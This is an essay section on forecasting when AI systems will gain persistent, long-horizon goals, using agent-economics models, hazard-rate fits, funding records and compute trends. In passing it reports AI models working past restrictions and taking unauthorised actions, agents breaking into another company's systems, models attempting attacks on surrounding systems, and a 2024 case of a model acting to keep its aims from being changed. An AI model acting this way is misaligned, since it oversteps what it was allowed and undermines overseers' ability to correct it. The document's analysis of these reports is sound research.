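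Carlsmith gives most weight to usefulness as a reason to build planning systems, and says he would take substantial comfort from learning that they had no special advantage. But he notes that translating languages and classifying proteins seem to need neither agentic planning nor strategic awareness, and that specialised systems may need less of both. The risks could also lead developers to avoid building planning systems. He also thinks people have often been wrong to predict that AI would need the same abilities humans use for a task. Self-driving cars in 2021, for example, had little broad understanding of what was going on, though one might have expected driving to demand it.

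### Services or agents

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) makes the fullest case against the usefulness argument. Drexler argues that buyers value AI for services, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single service requires every competence. LessWrong defines a service in this sense as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Customers will keep asking for new services, but automated research and development can supply those, with the development system kept separate from its products. He concludes that nobody needs a single self-modifying agent with open-ended goals, and that the practical incentives to build one "appear surprisingly weak". Separate components are also easier to test and can check one another's work.

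Carlsmith answers that a set of services can together act as a planner. To automate a chief executive's planning, a company might use one system to propose plans, another to predict their effect on earnings, a third to predict whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth to divide the chosen plan into tasks. The combination pursues long-term earnings even though none of the four systems does so alone. People could perform some of the steps as a check, but Carlsmith expects pressure to remove them because they would slow down the rest of the process.

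That pressure is central to the argument of Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI recommends actions and leaves the decision to a person, while an agent AI acts on its own decisions. If human review takes half the time of every decision, automating the rest can at most double the speed. Review also takes up a larger share of the time as the machine gets faster. If a task takes nine hours of machine work and one hour of review, and the machine work falls to six minutes, review accounts for 91% of the new total. People may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, Gwern estimates that human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games from around 2007.

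Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its data, its experiments and how long to think will learn more from the same resources. An agent can always decline to act, so at worst it should match a tool, provided it has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

Both arguments have good replies. Choosing training examples is a kind of action, but it is very different from pursuing an aim in the world for months. Systems can also have a degree of autonomy between giving advice and full autonomy. A trading program, for example, can act without anyone's approval while staying within narrow limits. Drexler denies that human guidance merely causes delay, since finding out what people want is part of providing a service. Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects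 the pressure to adopt them to remain.

Drexler's argument mainly concerns agents that modify themselves and have open-ended goals. He accepts that agents with stable, bounded capabilities are useful, and he expects open-ended agents to appear unless somebody actively prevents it, because so many people want to build them. A software job that lasts a week is still a bounded service, so his argument gives little reason to predict a later date for AI that can stay on task for a week. It gives a much stronger reason to predict a later date for AI with aims that reach beyond the task, because a buyer of bounded services has no reason to want such aims.

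### What a long job is worth

Developers have a commercial reason to want persistence because an agent that is less likely to fail partway through is worth more on long jobs. Suppose a job would take a professional 40 hours and is worth $2,000 if finished properly and nothing otherwise. An agent that fails at a constant rate of 5% per hour will finish it with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so the expected value of giving it the job is about $260. At 1% per hour, the probability is about 67% and the expected value about $1,340.

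The same improvement matters far less for short jobs. The table keeps the price at $50 per hour of human work.

| Length of job | Value if finished | Expected value at 5% failure per hour | Expected value at 1% failure per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $50 | $47.50 | $49.50 |
| 8 hours | $400 | $265 | $369 |
| 40 hours | $2,000 | $257 | $1,338 |
| 160 hours | $8,000 | $2 | $1,602 |

If a developer cuts its agent's failure rate from 5% to 1% per hour, hour-long help becomes about 4% more valuable, while week-long jobs become about five times as valuable. At the 5% rate, a 40-hour job is worth slightly less than an eight-hour job because the agent is much less likely to complete it.

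Costs make the incentive appear more abruptly. If running the agent costs $100 and checking the finished work costs $200, the customer breaks even when the agent succeeds 15% of the time, or fails at a rate of 4.6% per hour. If each failure also leaves $1,000 of damage to clean up, the agent must succeed 43% of the time, and the failure rate must fall to 2.1% per hour. Demand for long unattended work could therefore stay near zero for years and then appear within a few model releases.

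The customer could instead check the work every eight hours and have the agent redo any piece that failed. At 5% failure per hour, each piece takes 1.5 attempts on average, so the whole job takes about 7.5 attempts. If each check costs $50 and the agent costs $2.50 per hour, she spends about $530 and keeps about $1,470. That is more than the $1,040 or so she would keep with an unattended agent that fails only 1% of the time, assuming failures leave no damage. The result depends on whether she can spot a failed piece cheaply and have it redone without redoing the rest. If each check took a specialist half a day and cost $250, she would lose money. Developers thus have most reason to build persistent agents for work that is hard to divide or hard to inspect halfway through.

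### Whether the failure rate is constant

All these figures assume that an agent is as likely to fail in the fortieth hour of a task as in the first, with hours measured by how long the work takes a human, not the agent. Ord (2025) proposed this model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* to explain METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and related research. METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%. If the failure rate is constant, the 50% horizon is a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

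Under the constant-rate model, the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, or about three times shorter. In METR's data, the two horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports a larger gap across models than the constant rate implies, with the 80% horizon four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

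Ord later changed his mind. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who had added one parameter to the model:

probability of success = 0.5^((t / h)^k),

where t is the length of the task and h the 50% horizon. A k of 1 gives a constant failure rate, and a k below 1 gives a rate that falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates for AI models clustered around 0.6, with humans at about 0.37.

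This changes the value of the 40-hour job. A failure rate of 5% per hour corresponds to a half-life of 13.5 hours, and a rate of 1% to 69 hours. With the same half-lives but a k of 0.6, the less reliable agent finishes the job 26% of the time and the more reliable one 61%, so the job is worth about $530 and $1,210 respectively. Better reliability multiplies the value by 2.3 instead of 5.2. The incentive is still large, but smaller than the simple model implies.

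Even this correction may be misleading. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a curve of success against task length can't reveal how the failure rate changes *within* a task. If an agent had a 1% chance of failing each hour on half its tasks and a 10% chance on the other half, it would finish 94.5% of one-hour tasks and 34% of 40-hour tasks. Someone who extrapolated from the one-hour figure at a constant failure rate would expect it to finish only 10% of 40-hour tasks, and might conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, even though its failure rate is constant within each task.

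Zhao also tested whether the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. The task was artificial, but a 40-hour job may well be harder than an eight-hour job from the first hour.

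*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) offers some support for the original model. Over 10,664 runs, a constant chance of failure per step gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or cliff pattern, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a critical length. Assuming a constant rate is a reasonable first approximation when estimating the value of a long job, but it is unreliable for predicting when agents will reach very high reliability. Ord notes that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

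### What companies were selling in 2026

Companies now sell AI for long-running work. Anthropic advertised Claude Opus 4.8 for "the consistency to handle long-running work". Annualised revenue from its coding agent, Claude Code, grew from $1 billion in November 2025 to $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Claude Code had 54% of the enterprise coding market, according to the investment data firm PitchBook (2026).

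These sales show that customers pay for agents, but not how much they pay for persistence. A programmer who asks Claude Code for a five-minute fix adds to the same total as one who leaves it running overnight. To measure developers' incentive to build persistence, a forecaster would want revenue broken down by length of job, or the price customers will pay for a longer unattended run.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company writes that persistence makes such models useful but also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, the model often kept working towards its objective when it met a restriction that would have stopped earlier models, and it sometimes took actions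 nobody had authorised.

No customer had asked for that behaviour. It came with training for long tasks, as Carlsmith's by-product argument would predict. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and that training them to remember better kept them aligned for longer. The company therefore has both safety and commercial reasons to build systems that hold on to a stated aim.

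### What holds developers back

OpenAI paused access to the long-running model, added tests and a monitor that tracks entire runs, and then restored limited access. The pause delayed wider use, but it could not delay the arrival of whatever capacities the model had, because the model already existed.

A second pause did affect training. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model in development, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company halted reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold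 for longer. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" and says monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models being monitored. Experts told Fortune (2026) that investigating the break-in had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing. Staff can also put pressure on a developer by leaving. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused.

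Some observers saw the pause as ordinary self-interest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Joshua Saxe, who pointed out that no company wants to train models that create security problems and legal liability. Mowshowitz replies that OpenAI had long taken less care than its interests required, so its reaction is weak evidence that incentives work well. If self-interest explains the pause, further pauses are more likely after expensive incidents, but forecasters have little reason to expect one beforehand.

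The delay was also short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says that the company restarted the large run on 28 August and planned to release Astra soon. A delay of weeks can change the early end of a forecast, such as the chance of arrival within six months, but it hardly changes a median several years away.

Safeguards may have a more lasting effect on the kind of persistence that companies sell. OpenAI warns that its checks on Astra may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. It advertises Astra as a model that stays on task and stops when told to. In a test that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving the assigned problem, Astra never tried to do so, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried 56% of the time.

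Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have pulled back from Claude Code because of what it costs to run. There is less evidence that customers want tight limits on AI systems for safety reasons. The safeguards tied to the higher tiers of the EU's code also make the most capable systems more expensive to build and use.

One company's restraint may make little difference, because the arrival date depends on the first system anywhere to pass the test. If five developers could build a system and each has an independent 50% chance of holding off, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. If all five instead follow a single rule that has a 50% chance of stopping them, that chance falls to 50%. Causes that affect all developers therefore deserve more weight than individual promises. Incidents can be one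 such cause. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had seen similar behaviour in internal tests, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models.

### A procedure

A forecaster can turn this into a probability by answering five questions about her chosen criterion. The example uses the previous section's criterion, that an agent must stay on task for seven days in at least 80% of runs, and the probabilities are again invented.

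1. Who gains? Software companies would buy such an agent, and AI developers would use it for their own research. With several developers able to serve them, the forecaster starts at 95% for the chance that somebody builds the system once it is possible. If she could name no buyer, she would start much lower and rely on the by-product argument.
2. How much do they gain? She works out the value of a typical job at today's failure rate and at the rate the criterion requires, after costs. A large difference means that developers will pay for the improvement, so she keeps the 95% and may bring forward the date by which the system becomes possible. A small difference would lower both.
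3. What substitutes exist? Regular checks by a person can replace unattended persistence in much of this work, so she lowers the 95% to 85%.
4. What holds developers back? She ignores pauses of a few weeks by single companies, but sees a 10% chance of a binding rule that stops all of them until after her deadline. That leaves 0.85 × 0.9, or about 77%.
5. Could anybody build it by then? She answers this from technical evidence and keeps it separate from demand. If the answer is 40%, the forecast is 0.4 × 0.77, or about 31%.

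The answers to the same questions are very different for a system that acts, unasked, to keep its aims from being changed. Hardly any customers benefit from this behavior, and developers spend money to prevent it. Greenblatt and colleagues documented a case in 2024, although a forecaster who relied on demand alone would have expected it late or never. Forecasts of capacities that nobody wants to buy have to be based on what training produces by accident, and weak demand is little reason to expect them late.

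## Using research funding and research activity

Strong demand for a capacity isn't enough to show that anyone could build it by a given date. If a test score has risen for years, a forecaster can extend the trend. Without such a score, she has to consider how many people are working on the problem, who pays them, and how long comparable problems have taken. This evidence is indirect, so she should give it less weight as test results accumulate.

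### Continual learning, a capacity that had no score

In the broad sense, continual learning means any lasting learning after release, whether a system stores it in notes or in its parameters. It matters for persistent goals because a system that could write a goal into its own parameters would no longer need notes or a long conversation to keep it.

Henning (2025), in *Continual Learning*, argued that nobody can forecast when AI will become capable of continual learning. He drew on a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by Hendrycks and colleagues, which rates AI on the abilities that human intelligence tests measure. AI scored about zero on long-term memory storage. Henning accepted that forecasters can extrapolate in areas such as language and vision, where performance follows clear curves, but he saw no incremental progress in continual learning to extrapolate from. He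 concluded that if general intelligence requires continual learning, any confident date for AGI is an illusion.

One reply is that early forms already exist. Agents keep notes between sessions, and the company Cursor has updated its coding model from customers' use as often as every five hours. These are far from an employee who improves at a job over several years, but the difference is one of degree, and a forecaster can ask when AI will reach the stages in between. Forecasters who have no trend to extrapolate can also still judge that arrival next year is less likely than not, and use the history of similar problems to narrow the range of dates.

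Researchers have since built a score. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, give systems sequences of related problems in six fields. In one sequence, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table and column names. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it needs. Halfway through, the testers rename tables and reformat columns, so part of what the system has learned becomes wrong. They run every system twice, once with its memory intact and once with its memory wiped before each problem, and calculate

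gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

A hypothetical system that scores 0.40 out of 1 without memory and 0.55 with it has a gain of 0.15 / 0.60 = 25%. A highly capable model that learns nothing along the way has a gain of zero.

The best system in the first round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with all its earlier work left in its context, reached 25.4%. The same model with a notepad to manage reached 18.2%. A system that maintains a "playbook" of lessons reached 8.6% and was the most expensive, at about $63 per run. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Parth Asawa, who leads the project, described a typical failure in which a model forecasting furniture sales guessed too high, then too low, and then went back to its first guess instead of trying something in between.

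In late 2026, the published results give a level for continual learning but hardly a trend. They come from models that companies have since replaced. They also exclude systems that update their own parameters, though Asawa doubted that many of those could handle realistic tasks yet. Small differences between published scores can be misread. For example, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page lists the Sonnet system with an average gain of 0.241, which a reader could mistake for a decline from 25.4%.

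Work on the underlying problem continues. Leiphone's *强化学习大本营新作* (2026) describes a University of Alberta team's new framework for systems that forget old skills as they learn new ones. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a robot's world model that adapts after training when conditions change. Until the benchmark has several comparable rounds of results, Henning is still right that forecasters can't extrapolate.

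### What the public records contain

Grant records are an obvious source for measuring research effort, but even the spending totals are rough. In *Building better intelligence about investments in artificial intelligence*, Lane, Owen Smith and Weinberg put US federal spending on AI at over $3 billion in 2022 and call such figures only the best available estimates. Much of the difficulty lies in defining AI. When Texas applied a new federal industry code for AI, it found only 298 firms in the state, with 1,021 workers between them.

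Lane and colleagues prefer to track people. They used a database that covers about 41% of federal research spending at universities, and found 3,143 lead researchers on National Science Foundation grants who had also presented at major AI conferences. Spending records linked these researchers to more than 46,000 other people, about 30,000 of them students and trainees. This may be more useful to a forecaster than a dollar total, because students who work on a problem today can join a company's team in a few years. The forecaster would still need to find out how many of them work on the capacity in question.

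Named programmes are easier to interpret because the funder states an aim. DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched Lifelong Learning Machines in 2017 to develop systems that learn while in use and apply old skills to new situations without losing those skills. Some teams worked on complete systems, while others studied how animals learn, looking for mechanisms that engineers could copy.

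DARPA chooses hard problems, so a new programme is evidence of difficulty as well as effort. The 2017 launch was therefore not a clear sign that continual learning was close. Nine years later, Asawa could still bet that any three papers claiming continual learning would evaluate it in almost completely different ways, and he suspected that the lack of a common measure had slowed the field. Funding also doesn't show which idea will work. The best score of 2026 went to an ordinary language model with a long context, an approach that did not come out of the study of animal learning.

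Most of the relevant work may now be private. Lane and colleagues acknowledge that public spending can look small beside companies' spending on AI research. AI companies seldom publish research budgets by topic, and their total spending includes chips and data centres, which serve every project at once. When companies publish nothing about a problem, nobody may be working on it, or the people working on it may have stopped publishing. OpenAI was already using its long-running model internally when it published its account of the model's behaviour.

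Patents fill only part of this gap. Applications normally stay secret for 18 months, and a company can keep a training method as a trade secret instead of patenting it. Patents cite research papers, so they help show which academic fields contribute to products. For papers from 2010 to 2013, the average computing paper had 0.143 citations from US patents by 2018, compared with 0.027 for basic physics. These averages describe whole fields, so they can't be used to estimate when AI could acquire a particular capacity.

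### Forecasting which topics will grow

Published papers are the fullest record of research activity, and researchers can score forecasts based on them. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, sorted tens of millions of papers into about 100,000 clusters based on the citations between them. Each cluster roughly corresponds to one research problem. They then tried to predict which clusters would grow exceptionally, meaning their share of all publications would rise by more than 8% a year over the next three years.

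Four signs went into the forecast: how recently the cluster's share of publications had peaked, how new its papers were, whether those papers had begun to cite newer work, and how many had appeared in the 250 top journals. To score the result, Klavans and colleagues borrowed a measure from weather forecasting:

accuracy = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses).

A forecaster scores 25% if a third of their storm warnings are right and they catch half of all storms. That is roughly the state of the art for forecasting major storms three days ahead, and the researchers adopted it as their target.

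They reached it in six of nine fields for forecasts made from 2014 data, counting only clusters with at least 20 papers that year. In computing, about 5% of clusters grew exceptionally. Of the clusters the method picked, 43% did so, about eight times the rate from picking at random, and the method identified 64.5% of all the clusters that grew exceptionally. This works out at an accuracy of about 35%. Eight of its top ten computing topics grew as predicted, including software-defined networks and the internet of things. However, the researchers had set the weights of the four signs using data from 2013 and 2014, so the 2014 results probably overstate how well the method works.

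In *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021) applied this method to AI using a different, larger collection of papers. They identified 600 AI clusters and predicted that 161 would grow exceptionally between May 2020 and May 2023. In tests on earlier years, accuracy for AI clusters averaged only 0.19, or 19 hits for every 81 false alarms and misses. It ranged from 0.08 to 0.43, mainly because the clustering algorithm grouped the AI papers differently from run to run. Rahkovsky and colleagues also point to sparser citation links in their data. Boyack and Klavans kept working on the method, and their *Data for "An Improved Practical Approach to Forecasting Exceptional Growth in Research"* (2022) provides 81 candidate indicators for 20,747 clusters.

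Knowing who funds a research topic helps a little in forecasting its growth. About 27% of the AI clusters were forecast to grow exceptionally. The share was 35% among the clusters that the US National Science Foundation supported most, and 36% among those that the European Research Council supported most. For the European Commission it was 22%, worse than choosing clusters at random. These figures compare funding with forecast growth, because the actual growth had not yet happened. They also rest on patchy funding acknowledgements, since 86.9 million of the 104.9 million papers in the full collection named no funder.

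The greater difficulty in estimating when AI could acquire a capacity is that growth in the literature may follow a breakthrough. Researchers move into a topic once someone has shown that it works, and funders follow them. The University of Colorado Boulder (2017) identifies such feedback loops as a problem in predicting discoveries from publication data. If a grant committee rewards topics with many citations, those topics gain researchers and then more citations, whether or not they are the most promising.

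A research topic can also grow without AI gaining the related ability. The ten AI topics that Klavans and colleagues ranked highest in 2018 included generative adversarial networks, image captioning and word embeddings. None was named for large language models or AI agents, although relevant papers may sit inside clusters with other names. The researchers consider the method best for forecasts three to four years ahead, and even then it predicts only where scientists will publish. A forecaster who wants to know whether an agent will remember its aim still has to work out how growth in a topic relates to that ability.

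Inconsistent labels make that connection harder to draw. DARPA called its subject lifelong learning, while most researchers now call it continual learning. The test described on Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page has almost the same name as Asawa's benchmark, but it measures whether a model can learn new rules from material in its prompt and reason with them. A search for the abbreviation would count both. Grouping papers by citation is safer than counting keywords, because researchers who rename a field usually keep citing its earlier work.

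### From funding to usable technology

Even a successful project takes time to produce anything usable. The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 76 large American firms and reported in 1991 that, on average, about seven years passed between an academic finding and the first commercial product that depended on it. Another economist, James Adams, estimated in 1990 that research took roughly 20 years to show up in industrial productivity. The figures differ largely because a first product can appear long before a technology changes the output of a whole industry. Mansfield's figure is therefore closer to what a forecaster of arrival dates needs.

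Entire research efforts take even longer. Davidson (2021) lists 11 ambitious efforts in science and technology that eventually succeeded in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. Their median completion time was 75 years.

These delays are a poor guide to AI, because a company can put a new training method into a product within months, without building a factory or running a clinical trial. It is also hard to choose a starting point. Seven years from a grant awarded in 2026 gives 2033, but seven years from the launch of DARPA's programme gives 2024. All such averages also leave out research that never produced anything, so they describe only how long successful research takes. Davidson notes this selection bias in his own list and tries to correct for it.

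### Turning effort into a probability

Davidson's main contribution is a formula for a forecaster who knows only how much effort a field has made, that it hasn't yet succeeded, and roughly how hard such problems tend to be. He calls the result a semi-informative prior, meaning a starting estimate to revise as other evidence comes in. He developed it for AGI, which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost.

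The model treats research as a series of attempts, each with the same unknown chance of success. Let p be the chance the forecaster would have given the first attempt beforehand. Davidson represents that belief as if the forecaster had already seen one success in 1/p imaginary attempts. After n real failures, the forecaster has seen one success in 1/p + n attempts, counting both kinds of attempt, and so gives the next one a chance of 1 / (1/p + n).

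To find the chance of success within k more attempts, it is easiest to work out the chance that all k fail. Write a for the failures so far, imaginary and real, so that a = 1/p − 1 + n. The next attempt fails with probability a / (a + 1). If it does, she has one more failure to count, and the attempt after that fails with probability (a + 1) / (a + 2). When she multiplies k such fractions, everything cancels except a / (a + k). The chance of at least one success is therefore

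k / (a + k) = k / (1/p − 1 + n + k).

Davidson's central value of p for AGI is 1/300, with a year as the unit of effort. If we count from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field, there are 70 failures by 2026. The chance of success is then 10 / 379 = 2.6% over the next ten years and 70 / 439 = 16% over the next seventy.

The answer depends heavily on p:

| First-trial chance p | Within 10 more units | Within 70 more units |
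|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 7.8% | 37% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 29% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 16% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 6% |

Davidson favours values of p between 1/1000 and 1/100, and the ten-unit forecast varies sixfold across that range. He derives the range from several comparisons, all of which he considers fairly weak. A comparison with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build gives values from 1/3000 to 1/50. Notable mathematical conjectures have been solved at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year, but he doubts that proving a theorem resembles building AGI. He is more confident in rejecting the mathematician Laplace's traditional rule for a person who knows nothing, which sets p at one half. That rule would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years of the Dartmouth workshop.

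### When effort grows

The unit can be an amount of research instead of a year. If a field speeds up and gets through seventy units in the next decade instead of ten, its chance of success in that decade rises from 2.6% to 16%.

Davidson prefers to measure research effort in units of a 1% increase in a field's cumulative researcher-years. Doubling a small field's total therefore counts as much as doubling a large one's, which reflects the idea that later discoveries take more work. He sets the chance of success per unit so that a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for US research, gets the same forecast as it would from counting years. AI research had been growing by about 11% a year, which yields roughly 2.5 times as many units annually.

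Measured in years of ordinary growth, the 64 years to 2020 count as about 159 failed attempts, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40 more attempts. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 40 / (299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, compared with 4.2% when each calendar year counts once. The forecast rises less than the effort because faster growth also increases the number of past failures. If the faster growth had begun only in 2020, the chance would be 40 / (299 + 64 + 40), or about 10%. A recent surge of funding therefore raises the forecast more than the same growth rate sustained for decades without success.

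Measuring effort by the computing power used for the largest AI systems gave a higher central estimate of 15%. Davidson combined the different measures, allowed some chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with plausible values from 1% to 18%.

One objection to Davidson's model is that research isn't a series of identical attempts. A field may have to solve, say, five problems in order, so that success is almost impossible at first and likely near the end. Davidson tested models of this kind and found that, after a few decades, they agreed with his simpler one within a factor of two. A forecaster who doesn't know how many steps remain has to allow for there being only one. This defence of the simpler model works only for forecasters who know that little. Davidson accepts that his model ignores evidence about how close the field is, which some people will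 consider the most important evidence available.

### Applying the formula to continual learning

Continual learning is a narrower goal than AGI, so a higher p seems reasonable. Suppose a forecaster chooses 1/30, which implies an even chance of success within the first 29 years of serious work, and defines success as a gain of 80% on Continual Learning Bench (both choices are invented). If she counts from the start of DARPA's programme, nine years have passed without success, and the chance of success in the next five is 5 / (29 + 9 + 5), or 12%. If she counts from 1990, because researchers have studied the problem in neural networks for decades, the chance is 7%. With Davidson's p of 1/300, it would be about 1.5% from either date, so her view of the problem's difficulty matters far more than the starting year.

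If new funding means the field now puts in three units of effort a year, the five-year chance rises from 12% to 15 / (29 + 9 + 15), or 28%. To justify using three, she would need evidence that effort on this problem has tripled, such as a count of researchers, but most of them may work at companies that don't publish one.

She should also know when to stop using the formula. If the best gain on the benchmark rose from 25% to 45% over the next year, that would be strong evidence of progress. Yet the formula would lower her five-year forecast from 11.6% to 11.4%, because it would count the year as one more failure.

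## From investment to computing power to capability

Researchers are hard to count when most of them work for companies that don't publish. Computing power is easier to track because companies have to buy chips, contract for electricity and put up large buildings. Forecasters who rely on it start with investment, which pays for the chips and electricity used in training and experiments. They then account for better software, which raises effective compute by getting more out of each calculation. Finally, they estimate how much effective compute a capacity needs and when AI developers will reach that amount.

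### From money to effective compute

A training run's compute is

number of chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds.

An "investment" figure can mean either the price of the chips or the part of their value that one run uses up. In an invented example with round numbers, a company runs 100,000 chips for 100 days. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the company achieves 40% of that speed, for a total of about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. At $30,000 each, the chips cost $3 billion, but 100 days is about 7% of a four-year working life, so the run uses up about $205 million of their value. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, projects that the hardware for the largest models of 2030 will cost about $200 billion, while developing each model will cost billions.

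To find how fast effective compute grows, a forecaster multiplies three growth rates:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in calculations per dollar × growth in software efficiency.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 3.1. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), in *Trends in GPU price-performance*, compared 470 graphics chips, the type most often used for AI, and found that calculations per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, or grew by a factor of 1.32 a year.

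Together these rates imply that training compute grows 3.2 times a year. Epoch AI puts the growth at four to five times a year since 2010. The figures may differ because they cover different periods and because companies can also gain compute by training for longer or using less precise arithmetic, which chips do faster. A forecaster who has a direct count of training compute should use it in place of the first two factors.

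Software is the least certain of the three. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. This implies that software became about 2.8 times more efficient each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3 times.

Software gains can also arrive in jumps. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the start-up Magic, reports that the company's method is more than ten times as efficient as those behind the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download. If software efficiency normally triples each year, a tenfold gain is worth about two years of progress. However, the leading companies keep their methods secret and may already have made the same gain, in which case Magic's result wouldn't bring any arrival date forward.

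The three factors also depend on one another. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses software improvements that help more as training runs get larger. In its made-up example, one model design is 1.1 times as efficient as the alternative at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Epoch AI adds that researchers may need growing amounts of compute to discover new algorithms. If companies stopped buying more chips, software progress would probably slow too.

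### A worked forecast

Suppose spending doubles every year, hardware does 1.35 times as many calculations per dollar each year, and software becomes three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows by 2 × 1.35 × 3 = 8.1 times a year. If a capacity needs R times today's effective compute, and growth is g times a year, it arrives after

years = ln R / ln g.

A capacity that needs 1,000 times more would arrive in ln 1,000 / ln 8.1 = 3.3 years. If spending stops growing, g falls from 8.1 to 4.05 and the wait rises to 4.9 years. Even then, progress continues because the same money buys more each year. If flat spending also slowed software gains from threefold to twofold a year, the wait would be about seven years.

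The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Values tried | Years until arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute required | 10 times to 1,000,000 times today's | 1.1 to 6.6 |
| Spending growth | 3 times a year to none | 2.8 to 4.9 |
| Software growth | 5.3 to 1.8 times a year | 2.6 to 4.4 |
| Hardware growth | 1.5 to 1.2 times a year | 3.1 to 3.5 |

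The computing requirement matters most, because forecasters can narrow it down much less than the growth rates. Hardware matters little. A one-off change matters less than a change in a growth rate. If a company moved half the chips for its final training run to experiments, it would halve that run's computing power once, causing a four-month delay.

A forecaster who doesn't know how much effective compute must grow before a capability arrives can assign probabilities to a range of possible amounts. Suppose she thinks the required growth is between 10-fold and 1,000,000-fold, and gives each of the five factors of ten in that range a 20% chance. After 3.3 years at the original rate, effective compute has grown 1,000-fold, which covers the first two factors, so she forecasts a 40% chance that the capability has arrived by then. With flat spending, effective compute has grown only 100-fold,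 which covers one factor, so the chance is 20%.

### How models set the requirement

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate the computation needed for training in her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Her lowest anchor was the computation a human brain does while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations (10¹⁵ per second for a billion seconds). Her highest was the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. She weighted the anchors and combined them with forecasts of spending, hardware and software. Her median date for AI that would transform the world as much as the industrial revolution did was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to around 2040.

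The anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, and growth of 8.1 times a year would take about 19 years to cover that gap. The largest training runs passed 10²⁴ operations around 2023 without producing an AI that could do everything a person can, so a brain's worth of computation was evidently not enough with the algorithms of the time.

Several anchors in Cotra's model bear directly on persistence because they depend on how long a system must act before it gets feedback on its performance. If a system needs the same number of training examples either way, learning from week-long tasks takes about 10,000 times as much compute as learning from minute-long ones, which adds 4.4 years at the rate above. That assumption is pessimistic, since a system may learn most of what it needs from short tasks.

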